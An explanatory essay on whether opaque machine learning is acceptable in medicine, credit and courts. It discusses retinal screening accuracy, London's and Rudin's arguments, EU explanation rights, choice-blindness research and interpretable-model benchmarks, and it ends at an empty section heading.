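# Is machine learning opacity acceptable? Accuracy, explainability and the double standard debate

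## What is opaque in machine learning and in human judgement

In machine learning, engineers give a computer many worked examples and let it fit a model to them, instead of writing the rules of a task themselves. Some of the most accurate models contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow the path from an input to an output. This is called opacity, and an opaque system is called a black box. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use machine learning when they decide on loans, job applications, prison terms and diagnoses.

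Two arguments have shaped the debate over whether they may use black boxes for such decisions. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine a well-tested system need not be explainable. In a paper published online in 2018 and in print in 2019, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan objected to the double standard of requiring more transparency from an algorithm than from a person who makes the same decision. Both arguments depend on what people cannot understand about how a machine works, and on how much better they understand one another.

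### How a network comes to grade a retina

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye, and graders sort the photographs by severity, from no disease to the proliferative stage, in which fragile new vessels grow. Moderate or worse disease is called "referable", meaning that the patient should see a specialist.

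In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to detect referable disease. They used more than 128,000 photographs that ophthalmologists had already graded, according to the review *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. Training a network of this type goes roughly as follows. A photograph enters as a long list of pixel values. The network multiplies them by adjustable numbers, the weights or parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, and does the same again through many layers until it arrives at a probability for each grade. The weights start out random, so the first grades are worthless. A program then computes the loss *L*, a number that is large when the network gave a low probability to the ophthalmologists' grade. For every weight *w* it works out how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly,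 and it moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with batch after batch of photographs until the grades stop improving.

Engineers who build a model to grade eye photographs choose its layers, loss and step size, and they could describe the training procedure on a page. But training sets the final values of the weights, and few of those values correspond to anything an eye doctor has a name for. If a doctor asks why the model graded one photograph "severe", the complete answer is a chain of millions of multiplications, which is accurate but useless as an explanation.

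*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses two terms for opacity from Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how a model's parameters arose from the training data; small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples, can lead to a different model. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the trained model produces a given output from a given input, because it has more parameters than anyone can hold in mind.

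Neither kind of opacity prevents anyone from measuring how well the network grades. Validation means testing a system's performance on the task and the kind of cases it will meet in use. The testers take photographs that played no part in training, have a panel of specialists agree on the right grade for each, and compare. Two figures sum up the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
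- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly passes: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).

Sensitivity and specificity mean little without each other, because a system that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. Whoever sets the network's probability threshold for a flag trades one against the other. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* reports that the Google team tested its network on two collections, one of 9,963 images from 4,997 patients and one of 1,748 images from 874 patients. Sensitivity exceeded 96% and specificity exceeded 93% on both.

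Comparisons with working graders are more informative. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compares the two on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. For referable disease, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 0.97 against the graders' 0.74, and a specificity of 0.96 against their 0.98. This means that out of 100 images with referable disease, the algorithm missed about 3 and the graders about 26. Out of 100 images without it, the algorithm raised about 4 false alarms and the graders about 2. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* found a similar pattern in Indigenous Australians. For more-than-mild disease, the system had a sensitivity of 98.0% against a retinal specialist's 87.1%, and a specificity of 95.1% against 97.0%.

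These numbers measure only agreement with the best available human judgement, because the "right" grade is the one a panel of people agreed on. The Croatian review also notes that most of the evidence concerns diagnostic accuracy and that few trials have followed what happens to patients.

### Following a model, explaining an output, disclosing a record

A hospital that dislikes the black box could ask for an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. An example is a scoring sheet that adds points for each visible haemorrhage and refers the patient above a fixed total. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) gives the strictest test, which he calls simulatability: a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton points out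 that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can fail this test and be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also describes two other senses in which a model can be transparent. Each of its parts might have a plain meaning, or mathematicians might be able to prove that training always arrives at a single solution. Large neural networks generally meet neither condition.

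The hospital could also keep the network and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output by approximating the system. For a retinal photograph, this would often be a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the areas that most influenced the grade. Other methods repeatedly make small changes to the input and fit a simple, readable model to the resulting changes in output. Lipton also counts verbal explanations and comparisons with similar past cases as post hoc explanations. He thinks such explanations can be informative even though they often do not show how the model works. It therefore matters how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what produced the decision. Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations against critics who find them too unfaithful to help doctors, and the dispute depends largely on clinical evidence.

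Disclosure differs from both. The maker can publish where the training photographs came from, which groups of patients it tested the system on, how often the system erred and what the system is for. Hatherley and colleagues give a similar list, which includes known weaknesses and the steps the company took against bias. None of this information explains why the system gave a particular photograph its grade. It may still be what a hospital most needs when deciding whether to buy the system, and a maker can supply it as easily for a black box as for a scoring sheet.

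### What opacity puts at risk

Which of these would help depends on what the opacity is supposed to put at risk. Hatherley and colleagues take three worries about opacity from the philosopher Maya Krishnan.

One worry about opacity is that a doctor who cannot understand how the network arrived at "severe" may not be justified in accepting the grade and acting on it. Another is discrimination. A system may perform worse for some groups, or rely on a feature it should not use, and nobody can detect this by inspecting the weights. Lipton argues that the usual measures of accuracy offer little assurance that the software courts use to predict reoffending does not discriminate by race. The third worry is how to resolve disagreements. Suppose an ophthalmologist sees a healthy retina and the network grades it as severe. A colleague who disagreed could point to a spot near the edge of the image,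 and one of the two might change their mind. The network returns only a grade and a probability, which give the ophthalmologist no rational way to settle the difference.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that interpretability is a means to ends such as justification and non-discrimination, and that treating it as the problem itself hides other ways of reaching them. The retinal case partly supports her. A doctor who knows that the network misses 3 of every 100 diseased images, while graders miss 26, has some reason to accept its output without knowing how it works. Testers can also compare error rates between groups of patients without that knowledge, provided they have enough patients from each group, which is why the Australian validation is valuable. Disagreement between a doctor and the network is harder to handle. A second specialist can settle the case by giving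 another human opinion on the photograph, but the clinic still does not know what the network responded to.

### What European law requires

Whether something is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes systems that are opaque only to the people they affect, which he calls shallow opacity, from systems that experts do not understand either and systems that no expert could understand. A bank that knows why its software turned a customer down but will not tell her has created shallow opacity, which it could end by explaining the decision. The main European ruling on explanations arose from a case much like this.

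The legal basis is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which refers to a right to obtain an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals do not bind in the way articles do, so lawyers argued for years over whether a right to an explanation existed.

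The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her on each factor.

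The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data were used in the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company must provide an explanation even if its system is complex. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests case by case.

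The ruling requires something between the two sides of Lipton's distinction. The Court does not want the customer to be given every step of the calculation, but the words "actually applied" rule out a reassuring explanation that has little to do with the real process. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Anyone who can run a model can work this out by altering an input and reading the new score, even for a network that nobody understands. It is less clear whether that answer would satisfy the ruling for such a network, because the Austrian dispute concerned a formula that the agency wanted to keep secret.

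The right also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a retinal grade that a doctor reviews before deciding on treatment will usually fall outside Article 22.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions in which a person makes the final choice. Someone who is significantly affected by a decision, and considers the effect adverse, can ask whoever used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit assessment and border control, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The law firm Cobalt notes that medical devices fall under Annex I, so being a medical device does not bring a retinal grader under Article 86.

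Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, did not change the article or the Act's general start date, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk and nobody can invoke the right. The amending regulation has no provision on how the two dates fit together.

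The GDPR may change too. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would affect Article 22, but in March EDRi, a digital rights network, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states seemed to drop that part. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing articles remain in force until those talks produce a law.

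### How well people know their own reasons

Lipton doubts a premise of all these demands, which is that a human decision-maker could give an explanation. People can say why they made a decision, but their words are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached it. By his classification, human explanations are post hoc, and people have none of the forms of transparency he defines for models.

The best-known evidence comes from *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005). Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of these the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed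 only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting every suspicion they voiced later. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

The finding has held up outside the laboratory and with other material. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let supermarket customers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the samples. Customers detected no more than a third of the switches. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered people's answers to policy questions, and many participants defended the opposite of what they had said. The same circle of researchers in Sweden ran these follow-ups, so they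 are not fully independent evidence.

The experiments show that a person can give sincere and fluent reasons that played no part in their choice. The experiments do not measure how often this happens to a radiologist or a judge, who has training, time and a file to consult. Philosophers also disagree about what the effect implies for self-knowledge.

Few people complain that human judgement is opaque. Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner (2022) investigated why in *The Human Black-Box*, and Young (2022) describes their experiments in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*. Online participants read that either a human expert or an algorithm would assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, make a diagnosis from an MRI scan or choose a job candidate from a video interview. In all three scenarios, participants who read about the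 human said they understood the process better than those who read about the algorithm. Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide, a task that tends to expose gaps in what people think they know. Their ratings of their own understanding were lower for both, but the drop was larger for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

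The researchers think people project their own way of deciding onto other people. When they told some participants that laypeople could easily judge the risk of reoffending, those participants became more confident that they understood the human expert, but not the algorithm. When they asked participants to think about how they differed from a radiologist, participants felt they understood the radiologist less, while their sense of understanding the algorithm did not change.

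All of these ratings are of imagined cases. They show that people overestimate their insight into experts, but not how much insight an expert could provide if pressed. Bonezzi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that stricter transparency standards for algorithms that are inscrutable "yet more accurate" than people may harm social welfare. Young replies that this argument depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which has to be shown separately for hiring, medicine and sentencing.

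## London's case for medical systems that are accurate but unexplained

In a 2019 essay, London responds to a demand for explanation that predates today's neural networks. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout wrote that a doctor consulting a specialist may ask whether the specialist considered some factor, or how much one finding mattered, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. Swartout wanted the same from expert systems, programs that give specialist advice. He thought they should be able to trace their recommendations to the causal facts of the field and the principles for acting on them.

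London accepts that some experts can meet this demand. His ideal comes from Aristotle's *techne*, a productive skill that includes a theory of why its methods work. In Aristotle's example, an experienced person may know that chicken is healthy without knowing why, while a theorist knows only that lean meat is healthy. Someone who has mastered medicine as a techne prescribes chicken because it is lean. London's modern example is structural engineering. Engineers have mathematical models that predict, within known margins, how a bridge will behave under load, so they can tell a client which parts of a design can be changed. Outsiders can then judge the decision and hold the engineers responsible for avoidable mistakes.

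A deep neural network does not provide a causal explanation for its outputs. Its designers do not build in a theory of the disease, and the associations it learns from data need not be causal. London argues that doctors often cannot give a causal explanation either.

### Treatments that work and theories that fail

Doctors learned from experience that aspirin relieves pain and lithium stabilises mood. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium for more than half a century, and London notes that the reason for its effect is still uncertain.

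Theories of disease have been unreliable guides to treatment. According to figures London cites, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials at the end of testing, fail there. Some theories did serious harm before anyone tested them properly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, based on a theory of how the drugs worked that also turned out to be wrong. In a trial of large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A for people at high risk of lung cancer, the organisers stopped early because participants taking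 the supplements developed more cancer, and died more often, than the control group.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing should count for more than explanation. His cases support that ranking by showing that a plausible explanation can be a poor substitute for a test, but they don't establish whether an explanation is worth having in addition to a test.

London's argument applies only to fields where people understand the causes poorly, so it would not excuse an engineer who could not explain how a bridge stays up.

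### What London asks for in place of explanation

London rejects a blanket requirement that machine learning in medicine be explainable or interpretable, but he thinks hospitals need more than good laboratory results before they use a system. He wants regulators to restrict each system to designated tasks, much as a drug's licence lists the conditions it may treat, and to discourage likely uses that nobody has validated. In his view, developers should test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for the circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Before doctors use it, a prospective trial, which follows new patients forward in time, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Audits should continue afterwards, because clinical practice changes.

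These conditions are demanding. Most of the evidence on retinal screening measures agreement with expert graders, which satisfies only part of them.

For a system that does pass, London thinks insisting on a simpler model is dangerous. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients offset the loss of accuracy. A hypothetical programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the disease. It can use a black box with 90% sensitivity or an interpretable model with 85% sensitivity and the same specificity. The interpretable model would miss 50 more people who have the disease.

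- The black box finds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 cases and misses 100.
- The interpretable model finds 0.85 × 1,000 = 850 cases and misses 150.

Both models send the same number of healthy people for unnecessary tests, so the programme that chooses the interpretable one misses 50 more people who are ill without sparing any more healthy people a test. How many of the 50 are harmed depends on the disease and on how soon someone else notices it. The same reasoning counts against using a human grader who is less accurate than the machine.

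The calculation holds only if the interpretable model is less accurate, which many computer scientists dispute, and if doctors act on what the system reports. London's wording also allows a hospital to use the interpretable model if it can show that the model has another benefit large enough to make up for the missed cases.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case against London's view comes from a mid-1990s research project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is chance and 1 is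 perfect. On one data set the networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted factors.

Meanwhile, a colleague's program was learning readable if-then rules from the same kind of data. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, and they worked out the reason for the rule when the team asked about it. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that classified them as low-risk might have led hospitals to send them home.

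The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have fixed that one fault, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. But nobody could tell what similar faults the networks contained, so the team rejected them and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

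London reads the case differently. The data recorded who died under the usual care, and asthmatic patients really were at lower risk under that care. The model predicted this risk correctly and could have helped hospitals find other groups who needed more than the usual treatment. The mistake was to use it to decide who would be safe without hospital care. On this reading, the remedy is to work out which decisions a data set can support, validate the model for exactly those decisions, and forbid its use for any others.

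Caruana agrees with much of this. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), he writes that the same prediction would work well for an insurance company but badly for a hospital deciding whom to admit. He and London disagree about how anyone would have discovered in time that the prediction was unsuitable for admissions.

Ordinary validation would not have caught the error. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so predicting lower risk for asthmatic patients improved a model's score. A careful statistician could have foreseen the general problem without inspecting any model, since data on treated patients are a poor basis for deciding whom to leave untreated. Yet a team of specialists working with the data noticed only when a readable rule contradicted what doctors knew. London's prospective trial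 would probably have exposed the fault eventually, but the neural networks were candidates for such a trial, and asthmatic patients in it might have been harmed before the fault was found. If few of the patients had asthma, the average result could still have looked good.

The team could also have caught the error without a readable model, by running the network twice on each patient, with and without asthma, and comparing the predicted risks. But someone would have had to think of checking. Readable rules could miss such errors too. The original rules did not show that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. Caruana and his colleagues found both patterns two decades later, when they returned to the data with a newer kind of readable model.

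The newer model also bears on London's description of the case, in which the researchers preferred a less accurate model because it was transparent. It calculates a risk score as a sum:

score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Here *b* is a baseline, each one-factor *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each two-factor *f* is a coloured map of how the two factors combine. A standard formula turns the score into a probability. The researchers can correct the asthma problem by deleting or redrawing one curve. Caruana and colleagues tested this model on predicting pneumonia deaths and, using a much larger set of records, on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their AUC figures were as follows.

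| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Sum of single-factor curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| The same with pairs of factors | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees built in sequence) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

London's description fits the choice of logistic regression in the 1990s but not the 2015 model, which had the highest AUC in the comparison on pneumonia and practically tied for the highest on readmission. The table has no neural network, but according to the text, the old networks scored about 0.02 above logistic regression on this pneumonia data set, which would make them roughly equal to the new model. Caruana also describes the two as equally accurate. The gaps are small, and the records consist of named factors such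 as age and blood pressure, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

Deleting the asthma curve would make the model safer for admissions but presumably lower its AUC, because asthma did predict survival among patients who received the usual care. This supports London's insistence that accuracy means little until someone specifies the task, and it shows how a hospital could go wrong by simply picking the model with the highest score.

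In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, London (2022) later argued that medical AI will have to overcome structural problems in how medicine and health systems work, which affect the data that models learn from. The asthma rule is a small example, because the model had learned a hospital's habits along with facts about a disease.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

London argues that opacity is already familiar in medicine, since patients may take lithium without knowing how it works. But drug trials and network validation usually measure different things. A randomised trial measures a drug's effect by comparing the health of patients who get it with that of patients who do not. Validation measures only how often a network is right about a given group of people, and a network can be accurate without improving anyone's health. London demands prospective trials, which close this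 gap only for the systems that have been through one.

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question, found no consensus, and collected several objections to the comparison with drugs. One is that a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model's accuracy can drop sharply even in another hospital in the same city. A network that grades retinal photographs surpassed expert ophthalmologists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because they were taken in poor lighting. Another is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even though she does not know how it works. She might decide against it if the trials had included few people of the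 patient's age or ethnicity.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can check a black box the same way, by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. They add that an explainable model can fail in a new hospital as easily as an opaque one. Both points are fair, provided the maker discloses the data. But a doctor can compare only the characteristics she thinks of, and few would think of the lighting. London's continuing audits are therefore more important for networks than the comparison with drugs suggests. Lithium is the same substance in every clinic, but a network's inputs change with each clinic's cameras and record-keeping habits.

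Blackman and Veerapen offer a closer comparison than lithium for the opacity of a single recommendation. Doctors often diagnose a condition as "idiopathic", or of unknown cause, or settle on a disease because they have ruled out the others. By one estimate they cite, up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that never gets a biomedical explanation. Nobody concludes that these patients cannot consent to treatment. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines also rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them rather than simply obeying them. The comparison is incomplete, because doctors can explain their reasoning even when the cause of an illness is unknown. A doctor who has ruled out five diseases can list the tests that ruled them out.

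Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments count against autonomous black boxes, which decide without a doctor, but not against assistive ones, which a doctor consults along with other evidence. They think many critics confuse the two. London does not limit his case to assistive systems. He cites a trial of an autonomous retinal screener as a model for testing systems before use, and his reasoning arguably suits autonomous systems best, because patients get the accuracy that testers measured. When a doctor can override the output, the result also depends on the doctor.

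### Contesting a decision without reasons

An engineer's explanation also gives people some protection against arbitrary power, because they can see that the decision was not a whim. London thinks validation can provide the same protection in medicine. If regulators confine a system to tasks at which it has proved better than the alternatives, nobody can use it to impose hidden preferences on patients, and everyone can hold its users to the purpose for which it was tested.

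The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need more than accuracy from institutions they cannot avoid. They have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them and challenging mistakes. One of her examples is a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. The city fired some teachers because of their scores, and they could find nobody to explain why. A fired teacher could not have used a low average error rate to show that her own score was wrong, or to find out what to do differently next year.

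Vredenburgh thinks that evidence of unfairness, such as an audit, would usually not be enough, because non-experts cannot tell whether a criterion is objectionable until they know the reason for it. A job applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score does not know what to dispute unless she also learns that the employer treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to disclose their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them and provide free experts to help people use the information. She would often allow a complex model if a simpler set of rules described it well enough. She rules out opaque procedures where the stakes are high, the decision distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to comply.

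London wrote before Vredenburgh, but his premises support a reply to her argument. A patient cannot comply with a rule about the state of her retina. If she doubts the grade "severe", she is disputing a fact about her eye, and a second examination will help her more than the network's reasons. The hospital can also explain that its rule is to refer everyone the network flags because the network misses far fewer cases than graders do. That explanation consists of validation results, and it comes close to the kind Vredenburgh asks for.

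The reply is much weaker when a hospital rations care. If the hospital has ten intensive-care beds and a model ranks twenty patients, the ranking involves a judgement about whose claim is stronger, which a second examination cannot settle. The teachers and the job applicant are in a similar position. London made his argument for medicine, and it needs further premises to apply to them.

Other philosophers doubt that even these cases establish a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to protect what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a general right. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, thinks that individual decisions need reasons,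 since information about a system's overall performance lets people object only to the system as a whole. But he thinks someone must be able to explain only the final decision, and a doctor can do that while consulting an opaque model.

Buijsman's proposal works well when the doctor looks at the photograph again and finds the haemorrhages that the network presumably responded to, but less well when the network flags an eye that looks healthy to her. She can then either overrule a system that is right more often than she is, or refer the patient and admit that the network's track record is her only reason.

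## Whether explainability costs accuracy, and which of them helps patients

London's warning about simpler models applies only if a hospital must give up accuracy to get a model its staff can understand. Many computer scientists assume that it must, and call this the accuracy-interpretability trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that the trade-off is largely a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure.

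### Simple models on tables

Part of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records were messy and included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance more by reading its models, finding errors in the data, correcting them and retraining. In the end, its most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few factors. A benchmark that tests each algorithm once on a fixed data set doesn't measure this advantage of readable models.

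Another of Rudin's examples is weaker evidence because it does not test neural networks. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. The simple model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This suggests that courts gain no accuracy by buying a secret tool, but Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its maker published it. Long questionnaires also make errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes decided bail.

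Rudin also gives a general reason to expect good simple models. A finite data set rarely singles out one best model. Usually many models come close to the best score, although they differ in form and in some of their predictions. She calls this group the Rashomon set:

*R*(*ε*) = all models whose error ≤ the lowest error found + *ε*

Here *ε* is a loss of accuracy small enough to ignore. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that a person can understand. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data. Her argument makes an accurate simple model likely but not certain, and it is weaker where one kind of model clearly outperforms the rest.

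Even if a good simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. One of Rudin's methods looks for the model *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules in *f*)

With *λ* = 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point, so the formula can give up some accuracy to keep the model small. Rudin claims that small models usually lose almost no accuracy on structured data.

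Recent benchmarks mostly support her on data in tables, but one of the largest cannot settle the question because it included no black boxes for comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, 137 for predicting a quantity and 79 for sorting cases into two classes. For quantities, the best method was the Explainable Boosting Machine, which belongs to the same family as the sum of curves that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Plain linear models came near the bottom, so a critic who uses them to represent all interpretable models will exaggerate the trade-off. For classes, most methods performed about equally well. The team also measured training time, and an algorithm that searches for the smallest good decision tree took about a hundred times as long as an ordinary decision-tree algorithm.

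Two other comparisons did include black boxes. Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against the trade-off, though it concentrates on additive models like Caruana's. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared a compact interpretable model with carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees on 40 data sets, 16 of them artificial. On average, the model's AUC came within 0.014 of the ensembles', and it had 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect. It did worse where the outcome depended on three or more factors acting together.

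Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, took a different approach. They started with TabICL, a large pretrained network that can classify the rows of a new table without further training, and replaced its opaque last step with a weighted average:

prediction = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

In a medical table, *y*₁ would be 1 if the first past patient had the disease and 0 if not. The weight *w*₁ increases with that patient's similarity to the new one, and the weights add up to 1. A doctor could see which past patients determined the prediction. The researchers named the method KernelICL and compared its versions with a matched network that kept an opaque last step. The mean accuracies on 55 data sets were as follows.

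| Model | Last step readable | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, averaging many runs | No | 83.33% |
| Matched network with opaque last step | No | 82.91% |
| KernelICL, best version | Yes | 82.88% |
| KernelICL, nearest cases only, number tuned | Yes | 82.79% |
| KernelICL, five nearest cases only | Yes | 81.28% |

The tuned versions score at most 0.12 points below the matched network. But the version that averages a tuned number of nearest cases typically spreads its weight over the equivalent of 12% of the training data. With 10,000 past patients, that is about 1,200 people, more than any doctor could look through. Cutting the list to five makes it readable but loses another 1.5 points. The network also determines which patients count as similar, and that step remains opaque. The result therefore shows only that the last step can be made readable with little loss of accuracy, not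 the whole model.

### Images and language

Deep networks have their clearest advantage on photographs, sound and text. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later paper by Rudin and colleagues, accepts that interpretability means something different for raw data like these. Nobody can understand a photograph pixel by pixel, so Rudin looks at how experts explain images to each other, by pointing to a part of the picture and saying what it resembles.

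Some of her collaborators built this habit into a network for identifying birds. During training, the network picks out typical patches from the photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new photograph match these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The network bases its decision on these matches, so they are not a post hoc explanation. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes the researchers derived them from.

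This is encouraging for retinal photographs, but a deep network still computes the similarities. Telling a viewer that one throat "looks like" another does not show whether the network responded to colour, texture or lighting. The same limit applies to KernelICL. According to *No silver bullet*, "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, so whether an interpretable model has matched a black box depends partly on what researchers agree to call interpretable.

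Other researchers expect the trade-off to persist outside tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful, and that additive models lose accuracy when many factors interact. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems are too complex for readable models. None of the benchmarks above covers language models. Text has no short list of meaningful columns for a scoring sheet to add up, so the results on tabular data give little reason to expect a readable substitute for a language model.

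Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would make companies report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Neither rule conflicts with London's position, because he objects to giving up accuracy and neither rule requires that. A hospital would have to try an interpretable model first when working with tabular records, but might still end up using a black box to grade photographs.

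### From a correct alarm to a treated patient

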